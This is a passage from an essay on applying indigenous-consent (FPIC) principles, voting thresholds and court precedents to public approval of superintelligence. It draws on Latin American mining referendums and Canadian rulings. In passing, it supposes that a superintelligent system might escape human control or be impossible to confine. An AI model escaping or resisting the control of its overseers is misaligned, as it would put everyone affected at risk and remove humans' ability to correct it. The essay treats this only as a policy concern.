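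Sometimes a developer's warning about a rival will be accurate, and the developer will have no influence over that rival. People can still make a valid decision under pressure that the other party didn't create, as a country does when it joins a military alliance because it fears its neighbour. But their consent should last only as long as the reason for it. If voters approved a system only because a rival was about to build one, and the rival then stopped, the developer should have to ask them again.

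### Dependence on promised benefits

Promising benefits is not coercive in itself. Under FPIC, the two sides should negotiate a share of the proceeds, and a people may reasonably agree to a mine because they want the money. CGC's medical team, by contrast, made treatment depend on a signature, so sick people had to choose between their health and their objection to the oil company.

An AI developer could apply similar pressure by offering free AI tutors only to regions that voted for its project. A government could too, for example by cutting medical research and then telling patients that superintelligence was their only hope of a cure. Existing AI products make people easier to pressure, since those who depend on them at work may fear losing them. A government could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing before the vote that a refusal would not affect existing services. That promise would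 be harder to keep if the company providing those services also wanted to build the superintelligence.

Vague promises create a different problem. A voter who is promised "abundance for everyone" can't tell how much they would receive or who would pay. Residents in Turkana brought up the overdue classrooms before they would negotiate over new land, because they had learned to be wary when a promise wasn't kept. A developer that expected to make everyone rich could put the public's share into a binding contract, with a date and a penalty for missing it.

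## Counting agreement when a majority and a minority differ

Well-informed people who are under no pressure can still disagree about a mine, and they would disagree about superintelligence. A consent process therefore needs a rule for how much agreement is enough. Democracies usually add up everyone's votes. FPIC counts agreement separately within each people, and the two methods can give opposite results from the same votes.

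### Two levels of decision

A people decides by its own procedures, which need not produce unanimity. Under PS7, the IFC accepts that a people can consent "even when individuals or groups within the community explicitly disagree". Equator Principles guidance gives neither individuals nor sub-groups a veto. Under PS7, companies should also allow enough time to reach a conclusion that most participants consider legitimate. This standard is different from a majority vote. A council of elders might meet it without a vote, while a 55 per cent vote might fail it if people thought someone had packed the meeting.

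Dissenters still have some protection. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples says that each people should settle its internal tensions under its own laws and customs, and that the record of an agreement should include diverging opinions. In *PS7 Overview*, a training presentation for IFC staff, Baird and Villegas (2022) recommend following the people's own governance structure while making sure that women, young people and vulnerable members take part. These two aims can conflict, for example where custom allows only older men to decide.

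A majority of peoples cannot consent on behalf of another people. The oil company CGC signed agreements with four of the Sarayaku's neighbouring communities in Ecuador, but those agreements could not authorise exploration on Sarayaku land. When a company negotiates with several peoples, Baird and Villegas advise it to be open with all of them about how it has shared out the benefits.

A national vote, by contrast, treats all voters as one body, so belonging to a particular people makes no difference to the result.

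### A referendum that passes without the minority's consent

Suppose a country votes on a project that would affect two groups, and the smaller group is an Indigenous people.

| Group | Share of all voters | Approval within the group | Contribution to the national "yes" vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 70% | 63 points |
| Minority | 10% | 10% | 1 point |
| Whole country | 100% | | 64% |

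The referendum passes by almost two to one, but separate consent fails because nine-tenths of the minority refused. The minority could not have changed the referendum result, since 63 per cent would still have approved if all its members had voted no. The majority can win a referendum alone whenever about 56 per cent of its members agree.

Raising the threshold is a clumsy remedy. A two-thirds requirement would stop this project, but not if support in the majority group rose to 75 per cent. If a tenth of the minority always voted yes, the threshold would have to exceed 91 per cent to guarantee that the rest of the minority could block a project the whole majority wanted. At that level, any 9 per cent of voters could also block it, even if they were scattered around the country and shared only their opposition to it.

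Separate consent can also block a project that almost 95 per cent of the country supports, if everyone in the majority group approves and the minority votes 51 to 49 against. Such a veto is easier to defend for a dam that would flood the minority's valley than for a change to the national speed limit, which is one reason FPIC has a sliding scale.

### Weighing gains against losses

The size of the majority matters less if opponents have much more to lose than supporters have to gain. Suppose each supporter gains an amount G and each opponent loses an amount L. If a share p of voters are in favour, approval raises total welfare only when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means p must be greater than L/(L + G).

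| Each opponent's loss compared with each supporter's gain | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | More than 50% |
| Twice as large | More than 67% |
| Three times as large | More than 75% |
| Nine times as large | More than 90% |

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, derive an equivalent threshold for unions of countries. Under the European Union's Nice Treaty, a proposal needed about 74 per cent of the weighted votes. They calculate that this would be the best threshold if opponents of a change typically lost about three times as much as supporters gained. The 65 per cent threshold in the EU's 2003 draft constitution would be best if opponents typically lost about 1.9 times as much. They don't suggest that the negotiators reasoned this way.

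In the imaginary referendum, 64 per cent support is enough if opponents lose less than about 1.8 times what supporters gain. But the formula uses the same loss for every opponent, and the minority might lose its home while opponents in the majority group only dislike the cost. If each opponent in the majority loses as much as a supporter gains, the project lowers total welfare when each opponent in the minority loses more than about four times that amount. A yes-or-no ballot can't show this because it doesn't record how much each voter cares.

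The option with the least total expected harm can still be unjust. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak in a factory. The managers can send in a repairman who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death each. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 instead of 10, but Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. FPIC similarly protects a people from a country that would gain more than the people would lose.

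### Disagreement about a shared risk

The formula suits a conflict of interest, where some people would gain and others would lose. At a mine, for example, one village may get jobs while another loses its water. With superintelligence, those who voted for it and those who voted against it could share the same outcome. Extinction would kill both groups, and a system that cured diseases could cure people in both.

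Suppose everyone agreed that success would bring a gain of 1 and extinction a loss of 9. Each voter should then approve only if they thought the chance of extinction was below 10 per cent. Someone who estimated it at 2 per cent would vote yes and someone who estimated it at 20 per cent would vote no, though both wanted the same outcome. A 90 per cent yes vote would show that most voters thought the risk was low enough. It would not mean that 90 per cent would gain and 10 per cent would lose. If the majority had misjudged the risk and extinction followed, its own members would die too.

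A vote on a shared risk is partly an attempt to find the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Informed Consent* describes the Condorcet jury theorem as a central defence of democracy on these grounds. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single voter. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority has a 65 per cent chance, and that chance approaches certainty as the group grows. But voters who all rely on the same companies' forecasts aren't judging independently. And if the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger electorate makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

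*Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) explains that a unanimity rule protects people who know a change would hurt them but makes poor use of information when people are unsure of the facts. Under this rule, a voter's "yes" changes the outcome only if everyone else also says yes. A doubtful voter may therefore infer that the others have seen good evidence and go along with them, and several doubters may do so at once.

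Bouton and colleagues propose letting each voter say "yes", "no" or "veto". A change passes if a majority says yes and nobody vetoes it. In their model, people use the veto if they would lose whatever the facts turn out to be, while most of those who merely have doubts vote no and let the majority's evidence prevail. This rule protects a minority as well as unanimity does and uses information at least as well as majority rule.

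The proposal would work better for a small committee than for the world. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 1 per cent chance of vetoing superintelligence, the chance that none of them would veto it would be only about one in seven. A country might also veto it because it feared extinction, so the rule would not neatly separate conflicts of interest from disagreements about the odds.

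A better way to separate them is to have independent assessors report on the danger first, as in *Saramaka*. The public should still be free to reject the assessors' estimate because, as Hansson points out, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk for everyone else. He also argues that weighing average gains against average losses works best for decisions repeated many times, such as rules on road safety, where good and bad luck tend to even out. Humanity could not make up for a fatal mistake about superintelligence with better luck later.

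### The cost of reaching agreement

A demanding threshold protects people from being outvoted, but it also makes agreement harder to reach. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) base a theory of voting rules on this trade-off. In their theory, a person choosing a rule weighs the harm that others may impose by outvoting them against the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The harm falls to zero under unanimity, while the time and effort rise steeply as the rule approaches it. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

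This table uses invented numbers to show how the best threshold depends on the possible harm.

| Share that must agree | Expected harm from being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if the harm is ten times greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50 | 5 | 55 | 505 |
| 67% | 30 | 8 | 38 | 308 |
| 80% | 15 | 12 | 27 | 162 |
| 90% | 8 | 25 | 33 | 105 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

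The best of these thresholds is 80 per cent for the ordinary decision and 90 per cent for the more dangerous one. If the harm were 30 times greater, unanimity would be worth the effort of reaching it. Buchanan and Tullock similarly expect people to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could severely harm them. *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the same book, argues that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement took no effort.

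The cost rises so steeply because of hold-outs. When everyone must agree, each voter can demand most of the benefit in return for a signature. With a lower threshold, the others can get a signature from someone else. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, also from the book, gives the example of towns where a fifth of nearby property owners can block an exception to the planning rules. A builder there needs four-fifths of the owners to agree, so each owner has much less bargaining power than if all had to agree.

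At the other extreme, Buchanan and Tullock describe a rule under which any one person can act on behalf of the whole group. Superintelligence is close to this situation if any developer able to build it can expose everyone to the consequences. Almost any voting rule would give the rest of the world more protection than this rule.

Their theory also makes the starting point very important. If changing the rule takes unanimous agreement, a single country can keep the race going where developers are already allowed to build superintelligence, or block superintelligence forever where they are not. The Statement on Superintelligence starts from prohibition, so a high threshold for public buy-in would favour those who want to wait.

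### Hansson's objection to universal consent

Hansson doubts that a modern society could regulate risks by actual consent. If everyone exposed to a risk had to agree to it, a resident could stop her neighbour from driving through town, and the neighbour could stop her from heating her house with coal. People would block one another's activities, creating "a society of stalemates".

Philosophers sometimes avoid this problem by asking what people would agree to under ideal conditions. Hansson thinks this fails too, because people make decisions under risk in different ways and nobody has shown that they would all reach the same agreement. For superintelligence, a cautious person might look mainly at the worst outcome and a bolder one at the average. A developer that claimed everyone would consent would probably be assuming that everyone shared its attitude to risk.

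One reply is that FPIC gives the decision to each people rather than each person. This greatly reduces the number of possible vetoes, though a few thousand peoples could still produce a stalemate. A stronger reply is that FPIC requires consent only for serious effects. The effects of driving through a town are normally far less serious, so a rule that covered superintelligence would not have to cover every car trip.

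A stalemate over cars or heating would also make daily life much harder, whereas a stalemate over superintelligence would leave people with the technology they already had, and they could approve the system later. Hansson could answer that waiting has its own risks, since a person who might have been cured could die. Rae (1975) argues more generally that a universal right of consent is impossible. Someone who wants superintelligence, for instance, has not consented to live under a prohibition. Any consent rule therefore has to favour some starting point, and waiting has the advantage that people can usually reverse it.

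Hansson offers an alternative to universal consent. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what can override it. A greater benefit to society is not enough, because that would let some people profit from endangering others. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, because it would rule out most driving, even though drivers expose one another to similar risks and all gain from being able to drive. Hansson's final rule allows a risk if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

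He added fairness because of a hypothetical society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be alone. Superintelligence could create a similar division if its owners became immensely rich and everyone else gained only a slightly better chatbot. Superintelligence also lacks the reciprocity of driving, where people impose risks on one another, because very few people could build one.

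Hansson's rule could usefully limit what a majority may approve, but it can't replace consent. Under the rule, a government could decide without asking anyone that a system was fair and worked to everyone's advantage, whereas FPIC leaves that judgement to the people affected.

### Double majorities and group vetoes

Some countries and unions of states compromise between a simple majority and a veto for everyone. Under a double majority, a proposal needs the support of both enough people and enough states. The EU's draft constitution, for example, required the support of 55 per cent of member countries representing 65 per cent of the population, according to Barberà and Jackson. A blocking group had to include at least four countries, so three large ones could not block a proposal by themselves.

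Suppose superintelligence needed the approval of two-thirds of the UN's members, representing two-thirds of the world's people. India and China together could block it because they have more than a third of the world's population. The 65 least populous members could also block it, though they have only about 1 per cent of the population. The rule would protect small countries from a few very large ones, but it would let governments representing very few people refuse on everyone's behalf.

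Weighting countries' votes by population also has problems. Barberà and Jackson imagine a union in which two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. With proportional votes and a simple majority, the third country's representative always wins, so two of its citizens can outvote their compatriot at home and then prevail even if both other countries disagree. In this example, one vote per country produces better results on average. Barberà and Jackson would also give less weight to a dictator whose vote was unrelated to what the population wanted. This is sensible in theory, but a dictatorship is unlikely to sign a treaty with such a rule.

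Double majorities do little to protect a minority that is spread across many states. In the imaginary referendum, if the minority made up a tenth of the voters in every region, every region could approve the project with 64 per cent of the vote even though the minority did not consent.

Australia shows the same limitation. Changing its constitution requires a majority of voters nationally and in at least four of the six states. In 2017, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people called for a constitutional body, the Voice, to represent them to parliament. The Expert Mechanism cites their 13 regional dialogues and national convention as an example of Indigenous peoples designing their own proposals. In 2023, about 60 per cent of Australian voters rejected the Voice, and it lost in every state, although many remote Indigenous communities voted heavily in favour. The double majority rule gave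 Indigenous Australians no separate say, because they are a minority in every state.

A group veto gives a minority stronger protection. *Vetoes, Deadlock and Deliberative Umpiring* explains that power-sharing constitutions often contain strong veto points so that larger communities can't persistently outvote or ignore smaller ones. They matter most when a community's vital interests are at stake. To reduce the risk of deadlock, a constitution could require the community to explain to an independent court which vital interest the project threatened. The court would check that the interest was real, but not whether the national benefit outweighed it.

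For superintelligence, these rules could be combined. Each country would decide through its own institutions, and approval would require a large majority of countries and of people. Indigenous peoples would keep their separate right to consent, and article 27 of the UN covenant on civil and political rights would protect minorities' right to enjoy their culture. This would be slow, and a single people's refusal could block a system whose effects nobody could confine. It would at least prevent two or three powerful countries from presenting their own voters' approval as the world's.

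### The minorities affected by superintelligence

Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's population. The remaining countries have almost no say at present, but would have a large majority in a worldwide vote. Many of them might accept superintelligence in return for a share of the profits and some control over its use. Under a strict veto, a country could hold out for an unreasonable payment, though a large demand may be reasonable from a country being asked to risk its survival.

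People who want no part in superintelligence live in every country. Some would object to using it, perhaps for religious reasons or because they value human judgement. A government could meet much of this objection by guaranteeing access to human doctors, teachers and officials. That guarantee would not help people who fear that the system would escape control, since refusing to use it would not protect them. Because they are scattered individuals rather than a people with its own institutions, FPIC's rules for internal disagreement would give them a hearing but no veto. If they were outvoted, their best protection would be a limit on how much danger any majority may impose on others.

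Consent is harder to seek from Indigenous peoples in voluntary isolation, who avoid sustained contact with the rest of the world, often after earlier outsiders brought violence and disease. Sending someone to ask them could expose them to infections to which they have little immunity, and it would violate their choice to avoid contact. The Expert Mechanism says that this choice can itself express non-consent. States must respect it and protect these peoples' lives by protecting their territories and natural resources.

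If a group's isolation counts as refusing consent, a mining company has to stay off its land. Applying the same reasoning to superintelligence could make valid consent impossible. Treating isolation as a refusal of every outside decision with worldwide effects would give a few hundred people who have never heard of AI a permanent veto. But if their silence counts as agreement, a developer could expose them to extinction because they wanted to be left alone.

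Treating isolation as a demand for non-interference avoids both results. An isolated people has given no opinion on whether people elsewhere should use AI, but it has made clear that it doesn't want outsiders to enter or damage its world. Other countries could therefore approve a system if they could keep its effects away from isolated peoples, for example by banning new mines and data centres on those peoples' territories. They could not honestly promise that for a system with a serious chance of killing everyone. An independent guardian could argue against interference on an isolated people's behalf without contacting it, but should have no power to consent for it.

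### The minority that wants superintelligence

A minority may also want a project that most people reject. Suppose only 10 per cent of voters support superintelligence, many of them because they have illnesses that current medicine can't cure. Under the welfare formula, approval would still raise total welfare if each supporter gained more than nine times what each opponent lost. A majority should not ignore these supporters just because they are few.

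A strong interest still doesn't give supporters a right to endanger everyone else. Hansson would ask what justifies the risk to each person exposed, and a cure for someone else is not an advantage to that person. FPIC doesn't give supporters a right to have a project built either. Their claim would be much stronger if they could use the system without putting others at risk, but people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could confine it.

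The minority who want superintelligence could reasonably ask the majority to share the burden of waiting, which even Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A public that refused superintelligence could spend more on medical research and allow narrow AI systems for drug discovery. It could also set a date for reconsidering the refusal, so that supporters could present better evidence of safety. Someone who is already dying may not live to see that date, and no method of counting votes can fully answer their complaint.

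## Acting on a refusal: local mining votes in Latin America

If the public voted against superintelligence, someone would still have to enforce the result. Latin American towns have often refused mines, usually without the legal power to stop them. Walter and Urkidi (2017), in *Community mining consultations in Latin America (2002-2012)*, counted 68 local votes on large metal mines in Peru, Argentina, Guatemala, Ecuador and Colombia. About 700,000 people took part, and every vote went against mining.

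Social movements promoted these votes, usually with help from local governments, and many of the voters were farmers or townspeople who did not claim to be Indigenous. Most of the votes were not FPIC processes in the strict sense, but they show what happens after a community clearly refuses. Many FPIC cases never get that far because nobody asks the community for its consent.

The near-unanimous results may overstate local opposition. The organisers usually opposed the mine, so its supporters had a reason to stay at home. In much of Guatemala, people voted in public, where a lone supporter might have kept quiet.

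### Five votes and their results

The figures for the first three votes come from Walter and Urkidi.

| Place and date | Question | Turnout | Result | Legal status | The mine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambogrande, Peru, 2 June 2002 | Mining in the district | About 70% | 94% against | Not recognised by the government | Never built |
| Esquel, Argentina, 23 March 2003 | A gold mine near the city | 75% | 81% against | Not binding | Never built |
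| Sipacapa, Guatemala, 18 June 2005 | Mining in the municipality | 45% | 96% against | Not binding | Ran until 2017 |
| Cajamarca, Colombia, 26 March 2017 | Mining projects in the municipality | About 39% | 98% against | Binding under the law of the time | Exploration suspended |
| Cuenca, Ecuador, 7 February 2021 | A ban on metal mining where five rivers collect their water | High, as it coincided with a national election | About 80% for the ban | Binding, but only for the future | Licence revoked in 2025 |

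The gold in Tambogrande lay under the town. In March 2001, after strikes and riots, a hooded gunman killed Godofredo García Baca, a leader of the opposition to the mine. The mayor and the mine's opponents agreed to hold a vote, partly to prevent more violence. Peru's electoral office offered to help, but after the mining ministry complained that the vote was illegal, the office only gave advice and lent equipment.

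The government and the Canadian company, Manhattan Minerals, ignored the result. They said the formal environmental assessment was the only binding process, so the opponents blocked the assessment's public hearings. A state-owned company later revoked Manhattan's licence on administrative grounds that were officially unrelated to the vote.

In Esquel, Meridian Gold wanted to extract gold with cyanide 6.5 kilometres from a city of 28,000 people. Within weeks of the vote, the province of Chubut banned open-pit metal mining and the use of cyanide. Argentina's constitution gives the provinces ownership of their natural resources, so Chubut could turn a non-binding vote into law. It could also undo that law, and in December 2021 the provincial legislature opened part of Chubut to mining but, after riots, reversed the decision within a week.

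Sipacapa's vote came much later in a mine's development, when the company had nearly finished building the Marlin gold mine with a $45 million loan from the IFC. Most of the site was in a neighbouring municipality. The mine started production that year, and the company challenged the vote in court.

In 2007 Guatemala's Constitutional Court upheld Sipacapa's right to consult its residents but ruled that the result did not bind the national government. The court reasoned that a municipality may ask people's opinion on a mine but can't use their answer to decide the matter, because the national government grants mining licences. This reading of the division of powers is coherent, but it meant that the people of Sipacapa, who are Maya, could only advise the government about a mine on their land.

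### Colombia's rulings for and against local votes

Colombia's constitution lets municipalities regulate land use but makes the state the owner of the subsoil. Since a mine needs both land and subsoil, the Constitutional Court had to decide whose authority prevailed.

The court at first favoured the municipalities. In ruling C-123 of 2014, it required national authorities to agree with local ones on how to protect water, the environment and communities before mining went ahead. In ruling T-445 of 2016, about the town of Pijao, it went further and held that municipalities could regulate land use even if this amounted to banning mining.

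Cajamarca voted the following year. AngloGold Ashanti was exploring La Colosa, one of the world's largest undeveloped gold deposits. A local vote was binding under Colombian law if at least a third of eligible voters took part, and slightly more than a third did. The company suspended exploration in April 2017 and gave the vote as one of its reasons. Other communities used the same procedure. *Consultations and Competing Claims* analyses a database of 102 attempts to hold such votes on large extractive projects.

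In ruling SU-095 of 2018, the court reversed course and held that a municipality can't use a popular vote to veto extraction, because the subsoil and its resources belong to the state. An oil company, Mansarovar, had challenged a vote in Cumaral, where about 97 per cent of voters rejected oil exploration. The court said that national and local authorities must coordinate their powers and that neither may cancel the other's. It asked Congress to create a procedure for this coordination. The ruling did not itself overturn Cajamarca's vote, and it left intact Indigenous peoples' separate right to consent in the most serious cases.

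A good argument for the 2018 ruling is that oil and gold help pay for schools and hospitals across Colombia, so a vote in one town can reduce funding for every other town. But the state's ownership of the gold doesn't settle whether it should be mined, and an open pit destroys the surface that the municipality regulates. If the town can negotiate but never refuse, "coordination" may amount to little more than consultation.

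### Why some projects stopped anyway

Two of the mines in the table stopped after non-binding votes, and Walter and Urkidi describe others. The stage of the project seems to matter a great deal. In Guatemala, where they counted 57 votes, the only projects that went ahead afterwards were two very advanced ones, Marlin and Escobal. Guatemalan courts suspended Escobal, a silver mine, in 2017 because the government had not consulted the Xinka people. Most of the remaining votes concerned exploration licences. Many of those projects would probably never have become mines anyway, since most exploration doesn't lead to one.

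The type of company may also matter. Manhattan and Meridian were both "juniors", small firms that usually have to raise money for each stage of a project. Investors can easily abandon a junior whose only deposit lies under a town that opposes the mine. A large company with a finished mine has more money and would lose more by leaving.

Sometimes unrest had more effect than the vote. In 2009, more than nine in ten voters in Islay, Peru, rejected the Tía María copper mine. The government ignored them and called a hearing on the environmental study. Three people died and more than 400 were injured in the strikes that followed. After a UN agency found serious flaws in the study, the ministry suspended the project. The company has since revived it. At another Peruvian copper project, Cañariaco, the company stopped exploring a few months after a vote but blamed low copper prices.

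Communities tended to vote where opposition was already strong, so the same opposition might have stopped some mines without a vote. The votes measured that opposition in a way that a provincial legislature, a lender or a worried shareholder could act on.

### Cuenca and the Loma Larga mine

Cuenca's vote had much more legal force than Tambogrande's. Ecuador's Constitutional Court approved the questions in 2020 and ruled that the result would be binding, but only for the future. That exempted companies that already held concessions. The city's mining ban therefore apparently did not cover Loma Larga, a gold project in the wetlands above the city, because its owner already held a concession.

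A local water association had already held a vote on the same deposit, then called Quimsacocha, in 2011, and 92 per cent rejected mining. Walter and Urkidi note that the association allowed one vote per water right, so some families had several.

The Canadian company DPM Metals bought the project in 2021 and planned to invest $419 million, according to Mining Technology's *Ecuador halts DPM's gold project*. The government granted a construction licence but suspended work in August 2025. A march against the mine on 16 September may have been the largest single-day protest in Ecuador's history, according to CuencaHighLife's *Government revokes Loma Larga environmental license effectively ending the mining project* (2025). On 4 October the government revoked the environmental licence. It cited technical reports from the local authorities responsible for drinking water and irrigation, according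 to BNN Bloomberg's *Ecuador revokes environmental license for Canada's DPM to develop gold project* (2025).

The mine can't go ahead without an environmental licence, but the company's right to the minerals is separate from that licence. *Aclaración necesaria ante la pérdida de memoria de algunas autoridades*, a reader's letter in Expreso in September 2026, pointed out that the concessions were still in force. A later government could issue a new licence.

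Refusing may also be expensive. According to Mining Journal's *Ecuador revokes Loma Larga permit*, the decision would probably lead to international arbitration, in which a foreign investor can claim compensation from a state. *A Court Reopens Ecuador to Arbitration Voters Twice Rejected* (Martinez, 2026) reports that Ecuador's top court reopened the country to this kind of arbitration in June 2026, although voters had rejected it twice.

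### Whether a right to refuse is a veto

Towns like Tambogrande had no recognised right to consent. Indigenous peoples do, but governments and UN experts disagree about what their refusal does.

Many states deny that FPIC is a veto. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States all voted against UNDRIP in 2007, partly because of its consent provisions. All four later endorsed the declaration. But the United States said in 2010 that it understood FPIC to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, though "not necessarily the agreement of those leaders", an interpretation under which consent differs very little from consultation.

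James Anaya also rejected a general veto, but he thought a government needed more than a financial reason to override a refusal. He and Sergio Puig wrote that "mere commercial purpose, private gains or revenue-raising" is not a valid public objective for limiting Indigenous rights.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples considers the argument over whether FPIC gives indigenous peoples a veto a distraction that undermines FPIC. It expects a refusal to persuade the other side not to risk proceeding. A state or company that proceeds anyway enters "a legal grey area" and may have to defend itself in court. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary initiative for businesses, tells its members not to proceed after a refusal.

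The Expert Mechanism accepts that a state may sometimes override a refusal. Article 46 of UNDRIP allows limits on the rights it contains, but only if they are non-discriminatory and strictly necessary to protect other people's rights or to meet "the most compelling requirements of a democratic society". The state has to prove that its limits meet this test. It must also reduce the damage, pay compensation and share the benefits. The Expert Mechanism thinks large projects will seldom meet the test.

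A refusal of this kind works more like a constitutional right than a veto. A government can restrict free speech in an emergency, but free speech is still more than a right to be consulted about censorship. The right to refuse a mine protects people very little if the government that wants the mine also decides whether its own reasons for overriding a refusal are compelling.

### The conditions for override in *Tsilhqot'in*

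A Canadian case sets out the most detailed test. From 1983 the province of British Columbia licensed logging on land that the Tsilhqot'in, a First Nation, claimed as their own. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia*, the Supreme Court of Canada (2014) declared that they held title to much of it. Anyone who wants to use such land must obtain the title-holders' consent. If they refuse, the government can go ahead only by proving that the intrusion is justified:

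- It consulted the people and, where appropriate, accommodated their concerns.
- It has a "compelling and substantial" objective, judged from the people's perspective as well as the wider public's.
- The intrusion is necessary to achieve that objective and goes no further than it must.
- The expected benefits are not outweighed by the harm to the people.
- The intrusion would not substantially deprive future generations of the benefit of the land.

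The last condition comes from the government's duty to act in the interests of the whole group, including members not yet born. It also limits the Tsilhqot'in, who may build on or mine their land but may not ruin it for their descendants.

The test is easier to meet than Anaya's in one respect. The Supreme Court of Canada repeated an earlier list of objectives that could in principle justify an intrusion, including mining, forestry, hydroelectric power and general economic development, and most large projects could fit under one of these. But a government still has to prove its case on the facts, and British Columbia could not. Torys' *The Supreme Court of Canada’s Historic Indigenous Title Case* (2014) explains that the proposed logging was not economically viable, so its benefits could not be compelling.

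The ruling also gives some protection against governments that start projects before a people has proved its title. If a project began without the people's consent, the government may have to cancel it once title is proved. But proving title can take decades, and until then the government only has to consult the people and, where appropriate, accommodate their concerns.

### The Kebaowek First Nation and the nuclear waste site

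A later dispute tested whether UNDRIP had strengthened the position of peoples without proven title. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories wants to bury low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River, Ontario, on what the Kebaowek First Nation says is its traditional territory. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission approved the site in 2024. Kebaowek challenged the approval in court, relying on a 2021 federal law that commits Canada to implementing UNDRIP, including article 29's consent rule for hazardous materials.

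In February 2025 Canada's Federal Court ruled for Kebaowek First Nation, but it described FPIC as "a right to a robust process", not a veto or a right to a particular outcome. The court found that the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission should have used UNDRIP to interpret its duty to consult. The commission had given Kebaowek ten minutes for oral submissions and had not acted on requests such as one for hearings in the community. The court ordered a new round of consultation. The commission's *Consultation with Kebaowek First Nation on the near surface disposal facility* set out a plan to seek Kebaowek's position on consent before a new decision in autumn 2026.

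The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 16 October 2026. According to *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (Mach 2026), the court reasoned that the 2021 law creates a framework for bringing Canadian law into line with UNDRIP but does not put each article into effect immediately. Where Canadian law and UNDRIP conflict, Parliament must resolve the conflict in consultation with Indigenous peoples. Until it does, the regulator may apply the existing duty to consult, so its approval stood.

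Kebaowek had not decided by 19 October whether to appeal. The Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear *Gitxaala*, a similar case from British Columbia in which Kebaowek is a participant, so the question is still open.

The waste site has had a legal setback for a different reason. Persaud (2026) reports in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* that in May 2026 the court upheld a ruling that the environment minister had acted unreasonably in granting the site a permit under the law on endangered species. For now, Canadian law seems to protect the site's wildlife more firmly than article 29 protects the people.

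### Which authority could make a refusal of superintelligence hold

No source compares these cases with AI, so the rest is argument by analogy. When Cajamarca refused La Colosa, AngloGold could not mine the same deposit in another town. If one town, state or country refuses a developer of superintelligence, the developer can build it elsewhere, and the people who refused will still bear the effects.

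A town controls little more than land and buildings. It may be able to keep out a data centre, but even a building can have effects across a boundary. First Peoples Law (2026) lists a news report that Peskotomuhkati leaders in both Canada and the United States are concerned about a proposed underwater AI data centre. The Ontario city of Dryden faces a similar problem with nuclear waste. According to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026), it has asked the federal government not to fast-track a waste repository planned for a nearby site outside the city.

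A state or province can do more if it has power over the companies. California, for example, could forbid developers based there from training a superintelligence. Some developers might move, and the US Congress could override the ban with a national law. California would then be in Cumaral's position, with a clear local refusal and a higher authority that claimed the decision.

Countries differ widely in what their refusal could achieve. The United States or China could stop many of the leading developers by stopping its own. The Netherlands and Taiwan have few leading developers, but their companies supply machines and chips that developers elsewhere need. Kenya has neither leading developers nor such suppliers, so its refusal would have an effect only if it persuaded a country that has one or the other.

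Colombia's 2018 ruling suggests how to choose between these levels. The court would not let one town decide about resources that belong to the whole nation. By the same reasoning, one nation shouldn't decide about a technology that could transform or end life in all the others, whether it wants to approve superintelligence or claims a permanent veto over it. The decision would belong at a level where everyone affected has some part in it.

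No such authority exists. The nearest thing would be an agreement among the countries that host the developers and supply the chips, with inspectors to check compliance. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would have enough power, but its Executive Council would start with the United States and China as members. Other countries' refusals would bind the council only if the treaty gave those countries a vote or required their agreement before the halt could end.

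Esquel's voters had no power to ban the mine, but they persuaded the province, which had that power, to act. A large vote against superintelligence in many countries could similarly give the US or Chinese government a reason to act, and make investors hesitate. The Guatemalan votes suggest that this works best early in a project. A developer that had already trained a system would be more like the owner of the Marlin mine than a company with only an exploration licence.

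Cuenca's experience shows that a refusal also has to cover existing permissions. A law that banned only future superintelligence projects might not affect current ones, and a country that cancelled current projects could face claims from foreign investors.

### What a government would have to prove to override a refusal

If a country votes against superintelligence and its government wants to build it anyway, the conditions of the *Tsilhqot'in* test can be adapted from land to this case.

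| Condition | What the government would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | It discussed the risks and alternatives before the vote and changed its plans in response | A government that expects to override may not listen |
| Compelling objective | A danger or need that those who voted no would also recognise | Profit and prestige would not be enough |
| Necessity | No treaty, defence or narrower AI would achieve the same thing | Someone must have tried the alternatives |
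| Proportion | The benefits outweigh the harm to those who refused | Nobody can measure either well |
| Future generations | The system would not cost them their lives or their self-government | Developers may be unable to prove this |

Economic growth would be the weakest reason for overriding a refusal. The Canadian test might accept it as an objective, but Anaya would not if it amounted to raising revenue. Voters would also have already considered it when they refused.

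National defence is a more serious reason to override a refusal. A government that pointed to a hostile rival would have to prove how close the rival was and whether anyone had offered it a joint halt, both of which a developer seeking consent should disclose. It would also have to show that building a second system would protect people from the first. If neither country could control what it built, the second system would only add to the danger.

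Some of this evidence would be secret, but a court could examine it in private, as courts already do with some intelligence material.

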